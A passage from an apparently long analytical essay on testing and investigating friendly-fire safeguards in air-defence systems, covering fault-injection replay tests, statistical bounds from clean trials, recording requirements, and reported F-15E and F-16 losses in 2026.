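| Reports arrive 10 seconds late with new time stamps | A comparison with a second sensor raises an alarm, because the age check cannot |
| Radar's own position shifted by 500 metres | The landmark check fails and the system refuses to fire |
| Radar's heading turned by 1 degree, then by 107 | The landmark check fails both times |
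| Feed frozen, so the last message repeats | The system marks the tracks as stale and reports a dead feed |
| One friendly aircraft's IFF replies removed | The aircraft becomes unknown, not hostile |
| All IFF replies removed | The system reports an IFF failure and stops counting silence as evidence |

The seven faults make 21 pairs. In a few pairs the faults exclude each other, but the rest are worth testing too. *Gettysburg* had a failing IFF, reduced radar coverage and a new watch at the same time, and testing single faults would not have covered that combination.

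Testers learn more by increasing a fault in small steps than by running a single pass-or-fail test. Suppose a protected corridor allows for a heading error of 1 degree, and the tester turns the heading by 0.1 degrees at a time. If the landmark check first raises an alarm at 1.4 degrees, it misses errors between 1 and 1.4 degrees, which exceed the corridor's margin. At a range of 20 kilometres, these errors shift a position by 350 to 490 metres.

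The replay also has to cover long running times. At Dhahran the Patriot's range gate had shifted by only 7 metres after an hour, so a one-hour test would have found nothing. Testers can find such a fault without waiting four days by setting the clock ahead. The Patriot counted time in tenths of a second, so they could start its clock at 3,600,000, the count after 100 hours.

A recording cannot respond to the system's actions, such as a request for another radar sweep of a doubtful track, so testers also need a simulator like the one in which Borghoff and colleagues injected their faults. If programmers adjust the software until it passes every recording, they need new recordings for the final test. Some recordings must contain attackers, and the tester must report how many the system missed, because a system that never fires would pass every check in the table.

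### Linking several systems

Some faults, such as a reused track number or two versions of a message format, appear only when systems exchange data. *The Navy Distributed Engineering Plant (DEP) Bottom Up Review* (Foster, Flory and colleagues, 2009) describes how the US Navy looked for such faults on land. Laboratories around the United States housed real ship combat systems, including Aegis, and a typical test connected four or five laboratories over a secure network. A centre at Dahlgren, Virginia, sent each laboratory simulated radar input for the same scripted air attack at the same moment.

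The combat systems then shared tracks over simulated data links, as if they were ships in one carrier group. Analysts studied the recordings, mainly to see whether every system had the same picture of the air. Such tests cost far less than exercises at sea, and developers could test unfinished software early enough to fix it.

The set-up also limited what these tests could find. A simulated radar has a misaligned antenna only if someone writes that fault into the script. Operators had very little to do, so the tests covered only the machines.

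Foster and colleagues also found an organisational weakness. The committee that certified ships' systems gave the testers its objectives without the requirements behind them, and some of the analysis did not answer the committee's questions. The proposed remedies included a formal planning guide linking the requirements to the test objectives, and a table linking those objectives to the test design. A test of data safeguards needs similar links, with each trial tied to one safeguard, the fault that should trigger it and the recording that will show the result.

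Tests with real ships and aircraft find other problems. In the Navy's 2013 joint IFF exercise, incorrect start-up instructions for Aegis initially kept a ship from joining, and the Navy later corrected the manuals. Some units could not pass Mode 5 identities over Link 16, so analysts had to reconstruct the missing track data afterwards, a slow and complex process. DOT&E published a list of the equipment that worked together, including the F-15, the F-16 and several helicopters, but kept the details of the Patriot and Aegis faults in a classified assessment.

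In March 2025, three months after the shootdown, the cruiser *Chosin*, of the same class as *Gettysburg*, ran tracking exercises, some of them with the destroyer *Mustin* over the CEC network. The exercises revealed performance problems in both Aegis and CEC, according to *Aegis Modernization Program*, an entry in DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026). The Navy cut the test period short because of hull, mechanical and electrical problems on *Chosin*.

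DOT&E concluded it still had too little data to judge how well this series of Aegis software works. It found continuing software instability in the Aegis display system, where crews see their tracks, and reliability problems in the main radar. One version was unsuitable for operations because it was too unreliable and too often unavailable. The public entry gives no details of the CEC problems, so outsiders cannot tell whether they affected identities.

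### Testing with crews

Crews should not know which faults the testers have planned, since a crew that expects an IFF failure will look for one. Testers could make the IFF fail intermittently an hour before a change of watch, while friendly jets are returning, and measure how long it takes someone to notice. They should also record whether the crew tells the next watch about the fault and how many wrong labels the operators refuse to act on.

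Operators can also suggest situations that engineers would not think of. In the public version of a sensitive report from September 2025, GAO recommended that the Navy consistently include representatives of its fighting units in test planning. It also asked the Navy to decide whether to keep the capability its self-defence test ship provides. That ship can face live missiles because it has no crew on board.

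Another GAO review that year made 13 recommendations on weapons testing. The Pentagon fully accepted seven and partly accepted five, according to *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities* (2025). The Navy rejected the other, which called for test plans to explain how users would give continuing feedback. The Navy may have good reasons, but *Gettysburg* had sailed with IFF faults that its crew knew about from daily use, and user feedback would collect that kind of information.

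### Repeating the tests

A software update can break a safeguard it was not meant to change, as the partial clock correction in the Patriot did. Replays take few enough resources to run in full after every update. After a move or a power loss, the crew can repeat only the checks on heading, position and clock, then confirm that a friendly aircraft's IFF reply appears on the right track.

Linked systems are harder to retest because each one changes on its own schedule. If five systems can each run either of two versions, there are 2⁵ = 32 combinations. Six well-chosen combinations are enough to cover every pairing of versions between any two systems. Testing these six would catch a mismatch between two message formats but could miss a fault that occurs only when three particular versions run together.

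The Navy's testing lags behind its software releases. It plans six releases in the Aegis series that *Chosin* tested. The cruiser was running release 9.2.1 in March 2025, the month DOT&E published an early assessment of release 9.2.3. The Navy does not expect to finish this round of testing until the 2027 fiscal year. Equipment also differs between ships. According to DOT&E, the self-defence system on American carriers and amphibious ships has six variants, each with its own sensors and weapons, so a successful test of one variant only partly covers the others.

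### What a clean result proves

Suppose a system passes n trials without firing at a friend. If its true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, then

chance of n clean trials = (1 − p)ⁿ

The usual upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 percent. For more than a few dozen trials, it is close to

upper bound ≈ 3 ÷ n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 300 clean trials the 95 percent upper bound is therefore about 1 percent. The true rate may be far lower, but the test has not shown that. The table applies the bound to the 41,000 coalition sorties that flew near Patriot units in 2003.

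| Clean trials | Upper bound on the failure rate | Friendly sorties misidentified at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 4,100 |
| 300 | 1% | 410 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 41 |
| 123,000 | 0.0024% | 1 |

Patriots shot down two friendly aircraft in that war, about one for every 20,500 sorties. If each trial represented one typical sortie, a system with the same faults would have a 98.5 percent chance of completing a 300-trial test without a mistake.

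One failure in n trials raises the upper bound on the failure rate to about 4.7 ÷ n, so showing a rate below 1 percent takes about 475 trials instead of 300. If testers correct the fault, they should restart the count, because the earlier clean trials tested a different program.

**Trials that share a fault.** The bound assumes independent trials, but a crew that aligns its radar once and then runs 30 trials has tested that alignment only once. A common approximation is

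effective trials = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × r)

where m is the number of trials per session and r measures how alike the results within a session are, from 0 to 1. For 300 trials in ten sessions of 30, an r of only 0.1 leaves about 77 effective trials and an upper bound of 3.9 percent. For a heading error r is close to 1, which leaves ten trials and an upper bound of 26 percent by the exact formula. The same applies to people. If ten crews all notice a failing IFF, as many as a quarter of all crews might still miss it.

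Simulation adds more trials but doesn't solve this problem. In May 2025 the Navy finished simulated attacks on its *Zumwalt*-class destroyers to predict how the ships would defend themselves in more situations than the live-fire tests had covered. The Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E) was still working with the Navy's testers to make sure the simulation was used appropriately. Thousands of simulated attacks can rely on the same wrong assumption about how a radar behaves, in which case a run without failures limits the estimated failure rate only for the simulation, not for the real ship.

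Suppose that in one hour out of 1,000, friendly jets return during a raid while the identification friend or foe (IFF) system is failing, and that the weapon system fires at one of them in half of those hours. A test of 300 randomly chosen hours would miss the fault 86 percent of the time. If testers stage the situation ten times, the chance of missing it is about one in 1,000.

Testers can only stage situations that somebody has already thought of. The best source of situations to test is probably records of near misses, which are more common than losses. A peacetime count of near misses may be too low for war, when raids and returning jets coincide more often.

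### What the system must record

Investigators need the same evidence as testers, but they get only one run and cannot choose what to measure. The system therefore has to record the evidence before anyone knows that something will go wrong.

| What to record | What investigators can find out from it |
|---|---|
| Time of each observation, in one standard time, and the clock's measured error | Whether two events coincided, which the Danish army got wrong at Borris |
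| Age of the position and of the identity at the decision | Whether the system acted on stale data |
| Every IFF query and reply, position report, change of label and change of track number | Whether an aircraft was silent or the ship lost its reply |
| What the operator's screen showed, including warnings | Whether a warning reached the person who decided |
| Who approved, when, and in which mode | Whether a person approved the shot or only failed to stop it |
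| Software version, radar heading and position, and condition of the IFF | How to reproduce the failure in a replay |

Storing one kilobyte per second for each of 300 tracks takes about 26 gigabytes a day, which fits on a memory card. Screen recordings need more space, but the system could keep them for a few days and save them permanently only after a shot or a near miss.

Commanders may fear that a recorder will disturb the system, as they did with the Patriot in 1991. A one-way connection, which lets the recorder receive data but not send any, removes most of that risk. Another unit should keep a second copy of the recordings, because a hit can destroy the first copy and its owners may not want to publish it. Iran has never released recordings from the launcher that shot down Flight PS752.

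The log should also cover the shots that crews refused or called off. If a command expects four near misses a month and logs twelve, it can start looking for a cause before anyone dies. Testers can also add each logged case to the recordings used in the replay tests.

### Three F-15Es over Kuwait

Without published records, outsiders depend on statements and leaks, which have changed several times in the case of the three American F-15Es lost over Kuwait. The first official account, Centcom's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), put the losses at 11:03 p.m. Eastern time on 1 March (7:03 a.m. on 2 March in Kuwait). Centcom attributed them to "Kuwaiti air defenses" and said that Kuwait had acknowledged the incident and that the cause was under investigation.

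By 3 March, people familiar with the matter no longer thought ground fire was the most likely cause and instead suspected at least one Kuwaiti F/A-18, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*. The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026) reports that the Wall Street Journal published a similar account from three people familiar with initial reports. Centcom would not comment on the suspicion.

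These accounts do not strictly contradict the first statement, because "air defenses" can include fighters, but many people took the phrase to mean missiles on the ground. New Lines Magazine mentioned the Journal's report but still wrote that a Kuwaiti Patriot was generally accepted to be responsible, and used the case to warn about the Patriot's software. If a pilot fired, the incident does not support that warning.

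Some physical evidence supports the fighter account. A video appeared to show one F-15E spinning down with its tail on fire and both vertical fins missing. A former fighter pilot told Air & Space Forces Magazine that, because all six crew members survived, a heat-seeking missile with a fairly small warhead had probably hit the jets from behind. He found the incident puzzling, since a pilot who gets no friendly IFF reply should then identify the aircraft by eye, and an F-15E is hard to mistake for an Iranian aircraft.

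Kuwaiti forces had reasons to expect an attack. The War Zone's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Hornet Responsible For Shooting Down Three USAF F-15E Strike Eagles* (2026) reports that an Iranian drone had killed six American soldiers in Kuwait the day before, and that, according to the Journal's sources, several Iranian drones were entering Kuwaiti airspace when the F-15Es went down. It is not publicly known whether the American jets had their IFF switched on.

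In June three masked men on Iranian state television claimed to have caused the confusion by bombing an American camp in Kuwait from two low-flying F-5 jets. In *Iranian F-5 pilots claim credit for Kuwaiti friendly fire shootdowns*, Binnie (2026) adds that nobody had corroborated the report that a single F/A-18 shot down all three F-15Es. The Iranian claim is weak evidence. The men dated their raid to the second day of the war, 1 March, but the F-15Es went down on the morning of the third day in Kuwait, when it was still 1 March in American time.

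Little more has been officially established since the first day. Kuwaiti forces shot down the three jets by mistake, and General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said the cause was not enemy fire. The October update of the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026) still cited only Centcom's statement for these losses. The fighter account is more likely, but it depends on anonymous descriptions of early reports, and no public finding identifies the weapon or explains the mistake.

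The repair depends on who fired. If a Patriot fired, engineers should examine how its software classified the jets and whether it received their IFF replies. If one pilot fired, investigators should examine what his controllers had told him, whether he looked at the target, and what he could have learned between the first and third shots.

### The F-16 lost off Oman

On 4 December 2026 an American F-16 went down off the coast of Oman near the Strait of Hormuz. A drone boat rescued the pilot, who was in good condition. According to *Friendly Fire Believed Responsible for Downed F-16 Near Iran* (Gordon, 2026), people familiar with the initial review believed another American fighter had hit the jet. Centcom said only that the exact cause was under investigation, and as of 5 December there were no official findings.

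La Jornada's *EE.UU. investiga si derribó su propio caza F-16 cerca de Irán* reports that, according to a source who spoke to The New York Times, a second F-16 might have aimed at an Iranian cruise missile and unknowingly locked on to the first F-16. The first jet may have been chasing the same missile. If so, data would have been attached to the wrong object while two objects were close together in front of one radar. Investigators were also considering whether an Iranian missile shot down the jet with almost no warning to the pilot.

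The evidence against Iranian fire is mostly a lack of detections. Hindustan Times' *US probing downed F-16 near Strait of Hormuz as potential friendly fire* cites a CNN report that the military detected no hostile fire and intelligence officials saw no launch flashes on the ground. How much this counts depends on how often American sensors miss a launch, just as the significance of a missing IFF reply depends on how often friendly aircraft fail to reply. Intercepted messages in which Iranian officials asked each other who had shot the jet down are stronger evidence.

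Iran's military blamed another American F-16 for the crash, and the Iranian news agency Mehr withdrew its earlier report that Iranian air defences had hit the jet, according to *Iran's military blames friendly fire for US F-16 crash* (2026). Giving up a claim to a success makes Iran's denial a little more credible, though an American mistake also suits its purposes. According to The Daily Beast's *Pentagon Probes Alarming New Theory in F-16 Downing*, CNN's reporter said that neither hostile fire nor mechanical failure seemed to have been ruled out.

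If the friendly-fire theory is right, investigators should be able to confirm it fairly quickly, because the aircraft that fired would have survived. They can count its remaining missiles, and its recordings should show when it fired and what its radar was tracking.

An American official told CNN that near misses between friendly forces "have been common in the Strait of Hormuz", because escorting pilots have to fly close to drones and missiles. If so, Centcom had evidence of the danger before it lost the F-16. Finding out whether it counted those near misses and changed its procedures is as important as identifying which missile hit the jet.

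### What secrecy protects and what it hides

There are good reasons to withhold parts of these records. An enemy who knew exactly when a ship loses IFF replies could exploit the fault until the Navy corrected it. Witnesses may speak more openly if their statements stay confidential, which is why the US Air Force normally keeps its safety investigations separate from the accident reports it publishes. Publishing the findings of an investigation that involves an ally, as in Kuwait, may require that ally's consent.

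Delay alone is also weak evidence of concealment. The US Air Force published its report on a refuelling accident of 8 July 2025 on 12 June 2026, according to *KC-46A aircraft accident investigation report released* (Little, 2026). That took 11 months, even though the accident happened in peacetime airspace and involved no foreign government. Nine months without findings on Kuwait is therefore not unusual, but the unpublished Minab review shows that political timing can also delay a report.

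Secrecy harms, among others, people who operate the same equipment. Kuwait has both American-made Patriots and F/A-18s, and allied systems took part in the 2013 IFF test. A classified assessment can reach chosen allies, but engineers elsewhere and independent researchers will not see it. American crews can also be left uninformed. The Navy has a programme to tell sailors and trainers about the known limits of their linked systems, Foster and colleagues note, but the new watch on *Gettysburg* did not even know about faults in its own ship's log.

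Secrecy also prevents outsiders from learning whether the Navy has corrected publicly known problems. DOT&E keeps its findings on the effectiveness of the newer Aegis release in a classified report and planned to put its further recommendations on missile defence in another.

*Congressional report tallies 42 US aircraft lost or damaged* (Air Force Times, 2026) notes that even Congress's researchers compile aircraft losses from news reports and official statements, without access to classified damage assessments. Their count for the Iran war had risen to 81 by October, and they warned that classification and attribution could still change it. Any friendly-fire rate calculated from such a list is uncertain for the same two reasons.

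Much of the useful information would give an enemy little help. The Navy disclosed that *Gettysburg* could receive an IFF reply without attaching it to the shared track, and other designers can work out from that what to test. The exact conditions that trigger the fault can stay secret until every ship has the correction. Investigators could set a date for reviewing each redaction, so that details do not stay secret after the weakness is fixed. Allies may still have the old software then, and they would need the correction before the public gets the details.
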